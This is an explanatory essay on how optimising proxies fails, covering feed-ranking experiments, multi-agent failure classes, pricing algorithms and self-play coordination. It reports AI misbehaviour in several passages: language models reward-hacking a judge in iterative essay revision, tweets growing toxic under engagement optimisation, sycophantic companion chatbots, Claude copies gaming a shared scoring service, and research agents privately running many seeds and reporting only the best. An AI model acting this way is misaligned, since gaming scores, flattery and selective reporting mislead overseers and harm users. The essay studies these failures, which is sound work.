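In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. Rachel Metz reported for CNN Business that internal documents show the company soon planned a new ranking metric called "meaningful social interactions". It gave points for likes, comments and other responses, and took account of the relationship between the people involved. Facebook introduced it in early 2018 and said it would encourage people to interact more with friends and family.

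Facebook staff warned internally that the News Feed change was making the platform angrier, the opposite of its intended effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism, which attracted comments and reactions. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook the change had forced them to be more negative. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained about a post on things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while posts about self-care and animals struggled. Peretti was not a neutral witness, since BuzzFeed had built its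 business on going viral on Facebook, as the Wall Street Journal (2021) points out.

These documents are good evidence of what the metric rewarded, what staff warned about and how publishers said they had responded. The claim that the change left users angrier or worse off is an inference. Establishing it would require comparing them with similar users who kept the old ranking, because American politics was also growing more hostile for other reasons. Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history (Fox Business, *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*).

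The publishers' response resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial failure. A ranking algorithm can only select from existing posts. Once publishers learn which posts it favours, they produce more like them, which gives the algorithm more extreme material to select from.

The weights themselves may have been poorly chosen. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reports that, starting in 2017, Facebook's algorithm counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. A blogger's summary of that report, *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, adds that Facebook much later cut the weight on anger to zero without any effect on engagement. If that is right, the extra weight on anger was not increasing engagement, which was supposed to justify it.

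Like OpenAI's GPT-4o update, the 2018 change altered the proxy itself, so it isn't a clear case of over-optimisation in the strict sense.

### Switching the ranking off

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether removing engagement ranking affects people's political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, the researchers moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months.

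This is strong evidence against the idea that switching off the ranking would quickly make people less polarised. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is harmless, because a chronological feed has faults of its own. It showed users more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, although it showed them less uncivil content on Facebook. The ranked feed may also have been unusually mild at the time. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes research by Bandy and Diakopoulos which found that Facebook's changes to its algorithm around the election reduced visits to low-quality sources.

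Turning a ranking algorithm off does not necessarily undo its effects. In a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way caused no comparable change in views. The researchers attribute this asymmetry partly to the algorithm having led users to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off.

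The effects of optimisation pressure may therefore persist after it is removed, so a study that removes the ranking for long-exposed users could miss them. But a shift towards conservative opinions is not in itself worse for users, and the experiment found no significant effect on their wellbeing or on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party relative to one's own).

### Changing what the ranking favours

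Other experiments leave the platform's ranking in place and move particular kinds of posts up or down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, did this on X in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After leaving the feeds of 1,256 participants unchanged for three days, a browser extension moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others over the following week.

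Compared with a control group, participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In surveys inside the feed, anger was about five points lower among participants who saw fewer of the posts and about five points higher among those who saw more, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Neither change significantly affected time spent, reshares or likes.

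The experiment shows that a feed's content can affect partisan feeling within a week. It comes closer than the others to measuring how the effect varies with exposure, but it varied exposure to hostile posts and kept the weight on predicted engagement fixed. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones. Political posts in general attracted more than other posts, so engagement ranking may promote hostility mainly by promoting politics.

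In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, they assigned 9,386 desktop users to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured compassionate or reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another added news from politically varied sources. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which included a 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap between users' feelings towards the two parties. This effect is very small, but a platform could apply such a change to all its users indefinitely.

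Active time under the alternative rankings fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford speculates that X had pushed its ranking so far towards provocation that users found the alternatives a respite, which would mean X had gone too far even for its own purposes. Another possible explanation is that X's ranking had never maximised time, because it aimed at replies, retweets and other signals besides time. Stray has said that the researchers don't know why the platforms differed.

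The alternative feeds also made users' reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news reduced polarisation most, by 0.044, but had one of the largest negative effects on experience, at 0.068. These feeds were an improvement if the true objective is a less divided society, but slightly worse if it is users' experience. Someone has to decide which objective counts before an experiment can establish whether a platform has over-optimised.

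It would then need to vary how strongly the feed is optimised, for instance by giving random groups of users feeds that put several different weights on predicted engagement. All these field experiments either switched the ranking on or off or changed which posts it favoured. They also changed the feeds of individual users, so they did not measure how writers and publishers respond. That response was central to the complaints about Facebook's 2018 change.

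### The same loop without retraining

A feed algorithm learns from engagement by updating its models, but a language model can respond to engagement without any change to its parameters if the results appear in its prompt. Suppose a model writes a post, is given the number of replies, and is then asked to write a better one. If angry posts get more replies, the next draft may be angrier. Each round adds optimisation pressure, even though training has ended. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking when the score improves but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

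*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes another team's experiment in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement from a simulated audience. The tweets became more toxic as the model optimised them. This result shows a harmful side effect but not over-optimisation of engagement itself, because toxicity was a separate measure and not the goal for which engagement was a proxy.

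Pan and colleagues measured the proxy and the goal on the same scale. For five rounds, one copy of a model edited college application essays and another copy scored them and suggested improvements. People with a background in the humanities scored the essays with the same marking guide, without seeing the earlier versions. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model judge rated the edited essays much higher than people did, and people's scores fell in the last round while the judge's did not. People's scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or later declined.

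The conversation history was part of the cause. A fresh copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to people's. When the editor and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and people's was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that sharing a history leads both copies to misread the marking guide in the same way. GPT-4 showed less of this, and people's scores for its essays were rising again by the later rounds. Both models are now old, and the experiment started from only 23 essays, but it does show that freezing a model's parameters doesn't end optimisation if the model keeps receiving feedback.

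### Chatbots that hold attention

A chatbot can combine these routes because its developers may train it on data about which users return, and it may also adapt to each user during a conversation. The concern is greatest for companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance.

Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* summarises research on these harms. One analysis of more than 391,000 messages from the conversations of users who had poor outcomes found sycophantic behaviour in over 70% of the messages. The chatbots were also 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest after a user had done so. When the companion app Replika changed a policy, users mourned their altered companions.

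These findings show that people can become strongly attached to chatbots, and that sycophancy was common in conversations with users who fared badly. They can't show that tuning for retention was responsible, because the analysis selected users for their poor outcomes, and preference training can produce sycophancy even if nobody measures who returns. A direct test would randomly assign people to versions of one chatbot tuned with different weights on return visits, then track how they fared and how often they returned.

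In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of a user's considered wishes than long sessions are. This is a reason to target retention rather than time spent, but it is weaker when users become attached to the product. Someone may return to a companion chatbot to avoid the pain of losing it, even if the visits leave them worse off.

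## How other optimising agents add new failures

Once publishers knew what Facebook's ranking favoured, they changed what they posted, which changed the material being ranked. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such interactions create new ways for optimisation to fail. An agent here is anything that acts to increase some measure, such as a trading program, a company or a fishing fleet. That measure may work well as a proxy until other agents change their behaviour or more of them arrive.

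### Why agents misjudge one another

Manheim starts from the fact that every model simplifies the system it represents, and that other agents make a system much harder to represent. In Texas Hold'em poker, each player has two hidden cards, and all players share five more. With two players, there are about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and a third player multiplies that number by 903. (Manheim's totals for three or more players are higher because the formula counts some deals more than once.) Betting adds far more complexity, because players have to infer one another's cards from bets that are sometimes meant to mislead. Nobody can work through all the possibilities, so each player relies on a rough idea of how the others behave.

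Machine-learning systems also rely on rough models of other agents, often without their designers intending it. A system may in effect model other agents as random noise, or as never hostile. Like reward models, these models are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which several agents optimising at once can create.

Manheim concludes that failures are inevitable, but the argument supports only the weaker claim that agents' models will contain errors. An inaccurate model can still rank the available actions correctly.

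A multi-agent optimisation failure, by Manheim's definition, occurs when an agent that can do well in some circumstances acts against its own interests because of what other agents do. Nobody has to intend harm, and the system as a whole need not break down. Manheim divides these failures into five classes:

- **Accidental steering:** several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them did not anticipate, and this triggers a failure that a single agent could also suffer, such as the extremal failure described earlier.
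- **Coordination failure:** agents with compatible goals get in one another's way.
- **Adversarial optimisation:** an opponent exploits what another agent's model leaves out.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence.
- **Goal co-option:** an opponent controls the system that an agent runs on or depends on.

### Accidental steering

In one of Manheim's models, several agents share a goal, but each can see and change only its own contribution, x, which is also its proxy. The goal rises with the total contribution up to a threshold and turns negative beyond it. With an illustrative threshold of 10, and leaving out a constant, the goal is

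G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ if the total is at most 10

G = −(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) if the total is more than 10

Three agents that contribute 3 each bring the total to 9, so the goal is also 9. If a fourth agent joins and contributes 3, the total rises to 12 and the goal falls to −12. The first three agents have not changed their behaviour, and the fourth has only done what worked for them. Each agent's proxy is still 3, so it does not reflect the loss.

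As the total grows, the true result peaks and then declines. The effect of any one agent's contribution therefore depends on how much the others contribute. If the others contribute 6 between them, the result improves until this agent contributes 4, and then declines. If they already contribute 10, anything the same agent adds with the same proxy makes the result worse. A developer who tested the agent alone, at contributions of up to 3, would see only improvement.

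Manheim gives overfishing as an example. Fishing groups in different regions can each see their local stock, but the whole population collapses once the combined catch passes a certain level, and then recovers very slowly.

### The limits of a cap on each agent

One remedy is to cap each agent's contribution. In this model, a cap of c keeps n agents within the threshold only if n × c is at most 10, so whoever sets the cap must know how many agents there will be. The table assumes that every agent contributes as much as its cap allows.

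| Number of agents | Goal with a cap of 3 | Goal with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | −12 | 4 |
| 10 | −30 | 10 |
| 11 | −33 | −11 |

The tighter cap is safe for up to ten agents, but with only three it gives up two thirds of the benefit that the looser cap allows. A cap on the total would work for any number of agents if someone could observe every contribution and enforce the limit. Manheim makes a similar point about methods that have an agent settle for a good action instead of the best one. These methods can stop an agent from over-optimising by itself, but they can't prevent failures that arise when several agents interact.

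*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that it may be necessary to limit the number of agents that interact in the most important systems, either by technical restrictions or by something like a congestion charge. It also suggests forced pauses when a system's behaviour crosses set thresholds, citing the temporary halt in trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to later studies, high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

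Checking each agent separately has the same weakness as capping each one. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proves that every part of a system can pass its own check on every decision while the system as a whole breaks a collective rule. In lending, for instance, each component might treat applicants equally given its own estimate of their risk, while approval rates across the portfolio differ by more than the rule allows. The proof doesn't show how common such systems are.

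The proportion of harmful agents that makes a society collapse may depend on the society's size. In *WolfSociety* (2026), simulated agents exchanged messages and traded in a shared market. Some of them were harmful, unlike in Manheim's model, where every agent means well. Larger societies collapsed at a smaller proportion of harmful agents, although it took more of them in total. A percentage limit that proved safe in a small test could therefore be too loose for a larger population.

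### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

Manheim's main real example of accidental steering by automated agents involves two booksellers on Amazon. The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) explains that independent sellers there could use algorithms to set a book's price according to what others charged for it. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that used copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text, were available from $35.54, while the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each and rose in price every day.

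Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a copy, worked out the pattern by watching the page. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At this rate, prices double about every three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97. From there, the same rules would take about 51 days to reach the peak again.

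Neither rule would have caused trouble against a fixed price. If the competing copy had stayed at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and bordeebook $127.06. Eisen guessed that profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. He thought bordeebook probably didn't own a copy and was charging enough to buy one elsewhere if someone ordered it. Both would be sensible strategies, but together they made prices grow without limit, because the product of the two multipliers was greater than 1.

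A cap on either seller's price would have stopped the spiral because each program directly set one of the rising prices, whereas no agent in the threshold model controls the total. A cap on bordeebook's markup would have had to be about 0.17% or lower, since prices would still have grown at any higher markup.

The case shows that two simple programs can produce an absurd result that neither would produce alone. It is weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because both programs followed fixed formulas and, unlike pricing algorithms that learn, did not search for better prices. The damage was probably small, since buyers could still get cheap used copies and the sellers may have lost no more than a sale.

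### Many agents searching against one evaluator

Agents can also increase the total optimisation pressure without affecting one another. Suppose ten agents each draw 100 answers from the same model, a single evaluator scores them all, and the developers keep the best one overall. Each agent applies best-of-100 selection, which is 3.6 nats by the formula given earlier, but the group applies best-of-1,000, or 5.9 nats. If one answer in a thousand is bad but the evaluator scores it above all others, a single agent would return it about 10% of the time, and the ten together would return it about 63% of the time, even though each kept to a limit of 100 draws.

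*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that carry out research. Such systems often keep the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions, so the winner's curse described earlier gets worse as the number of candidates grows. Some systems start each round from the best candidates of the previous one. The total number of evaluations across all rounds then matters, so spreading the same number over more rounds need not reduce the risk.

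The total amount of selection can be hard to measure. Akhbari describes research agents that privately ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. Anyone who counted the shared results would have underestimated the selection.

In an experiment run by Anthropic, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on an AI alignment problem. They shared a forum and a code store, and submitted their results to the same scoring service. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that capping submissions stopped the agents from gaming the score only when the cap was extremely low, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same tricks appeared, because the tricks took only a few attempts to find.

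*The Little Scientist* (2026) measured how the true score changes when a proxy is used to pick the best solution from a growing number of candidates. Language models produced solutions to a genomics problem, which the researchers scored on a small proxy test covering 15 synthetic transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA) and on a full benchmark covering 53. They then drew samples of increasing size from each pool of solutions and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In one pool of 114 solutions, larger samples led to a lower score on the full benchmark because the solution with the highest proxy score was badly flawed. In another pool of 83 with no such solution, the benchmark score rose and then levelled off.

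It is therefore hard to say in general how much damage a larger search does. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes a research system built from several agents, says that using the same validation data to guide a search and to choose the winner inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) accepts that the gap between validation and true performance could in principle become large, but tries to explain why it stays small in ordinary machine-learning research. The two positions are compatible because the damage from a longer search depends on how much the evaluator overrates the candidates it scores highest.

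### Coordination failure

Agents can also waste resources by competing for them, even if they all want the same outcome. In another of Manheim's models, each agent has a limited budget and bids for a share of a fixed resource. Its share is proportional to its bid, and it needs the rest of its budget to use that share.

Suppose two laboratories each have 10 units of money and bid for time on the same telescope. If each bids 1, each gets half the time and has 9 left for research. Either could raise its share to two thirds by bidding 2, which looks like progress if its proxy is telescope time. But if the other responds and the bids climb to 6 each, both still get half the time and have only 4 left. Total research spending falls from 18 to 8, even though both laboratories value all the research equally.

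Manheim compares this to scientists who spend time seeking grants instead of doing research. An agreement to keep bids low would help both laboratories, but they need to notice the problem and find a reliable way to enforce the agreement. Manheim adds that agents may exploit the enforcement mechanism itself.

Agents can also clash without competing for anything. Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each copy had learned a rule that works where everyone follows it. The test was small, and the models are now old. Agents that can talk to each other could also agree on a side, though in traffic they may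 not have time.

### Adversarial optimisation

Unlike the failures above, adversarial optimisation involves an opponent that gains from another agent's mistake. In Manheim's first model, a victim wants x to be high and an opponent wants it to be low. The victim sees only a noisy estimate of x. The opponent knows where the noise is greatest and can select cases in which x is low but the estimate may be high.

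Suppose a program buys whichever item has the highest estimated value. One good item is worth 1, and its estimate is exact. An opponent offers items worth −1, whose estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these beats the good item only if its error exceeds 2, which happens 2.3% of the time. If the opponent offers ten items, the program buys a bad one 21% of the time, and if it offers a hundred, 90% of the time.

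Noise that is independent of quality can't push the average result of selection below its starting level. An opponent can get around this limit by adding noise only to low-quality items. An evaluator that works well on ordinary items can therefore fail badly once somebody knows how it works and can choose its inputs.

In Manheim's second model, the opponent exploits the victim's own selection. The victim's proxy equals its goal plus an irrelevant feature X, which averages zero. The opponent acts first and selects cases where X multiplied by its own goal is high. X and the opponent's goal are both positive in some of these cases and both negative in others, so this selection alone gains the opponent nothing on average. The victim then picks cases with a high proxy score. These tend to have a positive X, so the victim mostly keeps the cases that suit the opponent.

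Manheim's real examples include chess programs that choose openings their opponent plays badly, and financial firms that make trades to provoke others into buying or selling. According to Manheim, the energy company Enron also legally moved electricity prices in its favour by choosing when to schedule maintenance of its power plants or lines. It could do this because the market set prices by a known optimisation method.

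Input spoofing and filtering affect the evidence an agent learns from. A business might post false reviews of itself, or discourage dissatisfied customers from posting true ones. A system that learned from the reviews would be wrong about the business even if it handled the data perfectly. In goal co-option, an opponent can directly alter the agent's reward, data or outputs. This is mainly a computer security problem, and even a perfect proxy would give no protection if an opponent could replace it.

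### Whether five classes are enough

Manheim calls the list "conceptually complete" but doesn't prove it. The paper names three limits. Most of its examples involve two parties, so larger groups may fail in ways it doesn't describe. It leaves out factors that can make these failures worse, such as a crime-prediction system that sends more police to an area and then learns from the extra crimes they record. It also excludes failures that don't directly involve over-optimising a metric, such as bias learned from training data. In an earlier draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim hoped the five classes would cover everything without overlapping, but was unsure of either.

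The classes overlap. The published paper lists overfishing under accidental steering but describes it as a type of coordination failure. The Amazon case also appears twice, the second time under input spoofing, because readers of Eisen's post suggested that buyers could trick such pricing programs into offering discounts. The classification can still be useful, but a developer who has checked for all five classes can't be sure of having covered every possible failure.

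Many of the examples come from human institutions, including fisheries, research funding and Enron. They show that the mechanisms are real, but not how often AI agents will trigger them. In 2019, Manheim described the failures seen so far as "minimally disruptive" and expected them to get worse as agents became more sophisticated and more numerous. The toy models cannot test that prediction, because they contain no measure of how capable the agents are.

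Hammond and colleagues consider over-optimisation useful for understanding some multi-agent risks, but say that not all such risks fit the concept neatly. They classify failures by what the agents want and whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs between agents with the same goal, and conflict between agents whose goals partly differ. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as when sellers jointly keep prices high. Manheim's definition would not count successful collusion as a failure, because it covers only cases where agents harm their own results. Colluding sellers are better off, although their customers pay more.

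## Teams trained together that fail with anyone else

The two driving models that Hammond and colleagues tested clashed because researchers had taught them different rules of the road. Agents that learn together can also invent their own rules. In self-play, developers train an agent with copies of itself, or with partners that learn alongside it, and track the team's score. If the agent will later work with strangers, including people, that score is only a proxy for how well it will do with them. Cross-play tests this more directly by pairing agents from separate training runs.

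Self-play has produced superhuman players of Go and poker, but in those games an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. When two agents share a score, a partner's unexpected move hurts them both. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give the example of an agent that tries for a reward of 8, which requires its partner to make the best move, but gets only 1 because the partner makes a different one.

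### Codes that only two agents know

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game. Two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they pull the same one. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth.

A pair that pulls levers at random averages about 0.10. In self-play, both copies soon learn to pull the same full-paying lever and score 1. Which of the nine full-paying levers they settle on varies by chance between training runs, so two agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11. Training therefore raises the self-play score tenfold but barely changes the score with strangers. Strangers would do best with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest. Self-play never settles on it, because a matching pair can get 1 from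 any other lever.

The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They score up to 25 points by building five stacks, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. The game ends if they misplay three cards.

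Hints are scarce, so players gain by giving them extra meanings. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

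### Training with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, uses the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave the game itself unchanged. In Hanabi, swapping the names of the colours makes no difference to the rules. Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play instead maximises

average over relabellings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

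During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling, which changes from game to game. A hint that one agent gives as red may reach the other as blue. A code that depends on the word "red" therefore stops working, and the agents have to rely on information that relabelling doesn't change, such as which cards share a colour. In the lever game, relabelling the nine levers with the full reward reduces the expected reward for choosing any one of them to 0.11, so the agents learn to pull the 0.9 lever.

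The researchers added other-play to an existing Hanabi method called SAD, with and without an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. They trained 12 agents with each combination and tested them in all pairings.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
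| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at them would have no reason to prefer one method. Even the worst cross-play score is probably a little higher than untrained agents would get, since players playing cards at random would score about one point before their third mistake. Self-play therefore seems to have done little to raise the score with strangers, as in the lever game. The paper reports only the final scores, so an earlier version of the agents might have done better with strangers.

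Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. A bot that other researchers had written by hand to play with people had averaged about 15 points, so the other-play agent did about as well as that bot but not clearly better.

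Cross-play is only a proxy for playing with people. The self-play agent in this test scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed, but less than half that with people. Agents that share a design and a training method may learn similar codes. Hu and colleagues treat a high cross-play score as necessary but not sufficient for working with people.

Other-play blocks a code only if it depends on a symmetry the designers listed. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well whatever the colours are called. Larger networks developed more varied strategies and did worse in cross-play than the simplest networks.

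### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues paired agents trained through self-play with people in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a dish for 20 points. The five kitchen layouts pose different problems, such as narrow spaces where the cooks get in each other's way.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each layout and trained two models to imitate them, each on half of the data. They used one model as a training partner and the other as a simulated person for testing. Agents trained through self-play did very well when paired with themselves and much worse with the simulated person. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the simulated person was a poorer cook. But an agent trained with the first human model did considerably better with the second,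 so the self-play agents lacked something they could have learned. Training a population of three agents together did not solve the problem.

Sixty people then each played with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three layouts and about the same as the best of them in two. Its advantage was smaller than with the simulated person, possibly because people adapted to the agents' habits. The advantage was statistically significant after the researchers removed 41 games, many from people who had mostly tested or obstructed the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

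In one layout, self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited there for a soup while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues speculate that the agents grew more specialised as training went on, which would mean that longer training made them worse partners. They did not test agents from different stages of training with people.

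A model of a person is also a learned proxy, and an agent can rely on it too heavily. One planner worked out nearly the best response to its partner's predicted moves. It did well when it had an exact model of the simulated person it was paired with. When it planned with a different human model, the pair often got stuck in loops and earned little or no reward, partly because both human models always chose their most likely action.

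### Unfamiliar situations

An agent can fail with a stranger even if they have no conflicting conventions. Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) show this in *OvercookedV2* with a guessing game. One player sees a cat or a dog and chooses a button to press, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button they choose, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so the second player can always name the animal. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each had seen only the bulbs that its training partner lit.

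Gessler and colleagues suspected that most failures in Overcooked were of this kind. They trained ten agents, let them play in every pairing, and saved situations that came up. Each agent then continued training in self-play, but started its games from these situations.

In one layout, this raised cross-play from 59 points to 140, while self-play rose only from 163 to 184. In another, cross-play rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the gap between self-play and cross-play. This is less clear in the ring-shaped kitchen, where cross-play rose from 96 to 198, but self-play also improved and the gap narrowed only from 118 points to 71. The saved situations also came from the same agents that later served as test partners, which probably made the test easier than playing with entirely new partners.

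In the two remaining layouts, cross-play matched self-play without any special training. But when Gessler and colleagues played the simpler of the two with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, an unusual move, such as leaving plates on several counters, stopped the agents from making progress. Agents with the same narrow habits can pass a cross-play test together and still fail with a person who plays differently.

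In the new version of the game, the cooks must communicate because only one of them can see which recipe to make, and delivering the wrong dish loses points. In some kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can give up points to press a button that displays it. In others, the cooks get a signal after a correct delivery, or can learn the recipe only from the ingredients their partner uses. The table compares self-play, self-play from saved situations, other-play, and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with a fixed group of self-play agents and earlier versions of them.

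| Source of information and kitchen | Self-play agents with their own partner | Self-play agents in cross-play | Saved situations in cross-play | Other-play in cross-play | Fictitious co-play in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Button, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Delivery signal, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Delivery signal, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
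| Partner's cooking, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Partner's cooking, wide | about 180 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In four of the six kitchens, the average self-play agent did worse with a stranger than if both cooks had stood still. Some agents put an ingredient on a counter as a private signal, and a partner who read it differently kept delivering the wrong dish. An untrained pair would seldom finish a soup and would score close to zero, so training probably lowered the score with strangers in these kitchens. In the lever game, training had only failed to raise it, because a misunderstood signal there did not lead to an action that loses points. The researchers tested cross-play only at the end of training, so it is unknown whether the score rose at first. Results also varied widely between pairs.

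Fictitious co-play had no negative average scores, but most of its scores were very low. The researchers argue that agents will need to work out a shared code during the game, which none of the four methods teaches well.

### Varying both partners and kitchens

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, train an agent with many partners in many kitchens. They train several agents by self-play across randomly generated kitchens and save a copy of each at an early, middle and late stage. The saved copies serve as fixed partners for a new agent, which also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like after the next move. To predict this accurately, the new agent has to anticipate what its partner will do.

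A simpler task shows why it matters to vary both partners and environments in training. Two agents score when they both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by ordinary self-play or fictitious co-play failed when the goals were in new places. An agent trained by self-play with many goal positions handled new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied positions and varied partners.

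In Overcooked, 73 people played one game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. It seemed to adjust to its partner's skill. With a capable partner it put an onion in the nearest pot, but with a weak one it walked to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup got cooked.

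This is good evidence that varied training helps with people in Overcooked, though the study did not pair people with an ordinary self-play agent. It used the original game, in which unfamiliar situations account for much of the difficulty. The method has not yet been tested when partners have to share hidden information, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the newer benchmark as a next step.

### What people expect from a partner

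Even an agent that avoids arbitrary codes may not understand the ones people use. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much players get from a hint beyond its literal content. Suppose the hints and the visible cards leave eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of which fit the stacks. A player who took the hints literally would expect playing the card to fail 62.5% of the time. If players who make such plays fail much less often, their partners' choices must have conveyed more than the hints' literal content. The convention gap is the predicted failure rate minus the actual one.

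In games between experienced people on a public website, the gap was 26.2 percentage points. In simulated games between rule-based agents, it was −0.6 points, mainly because most of the cards these agents played could not fail.

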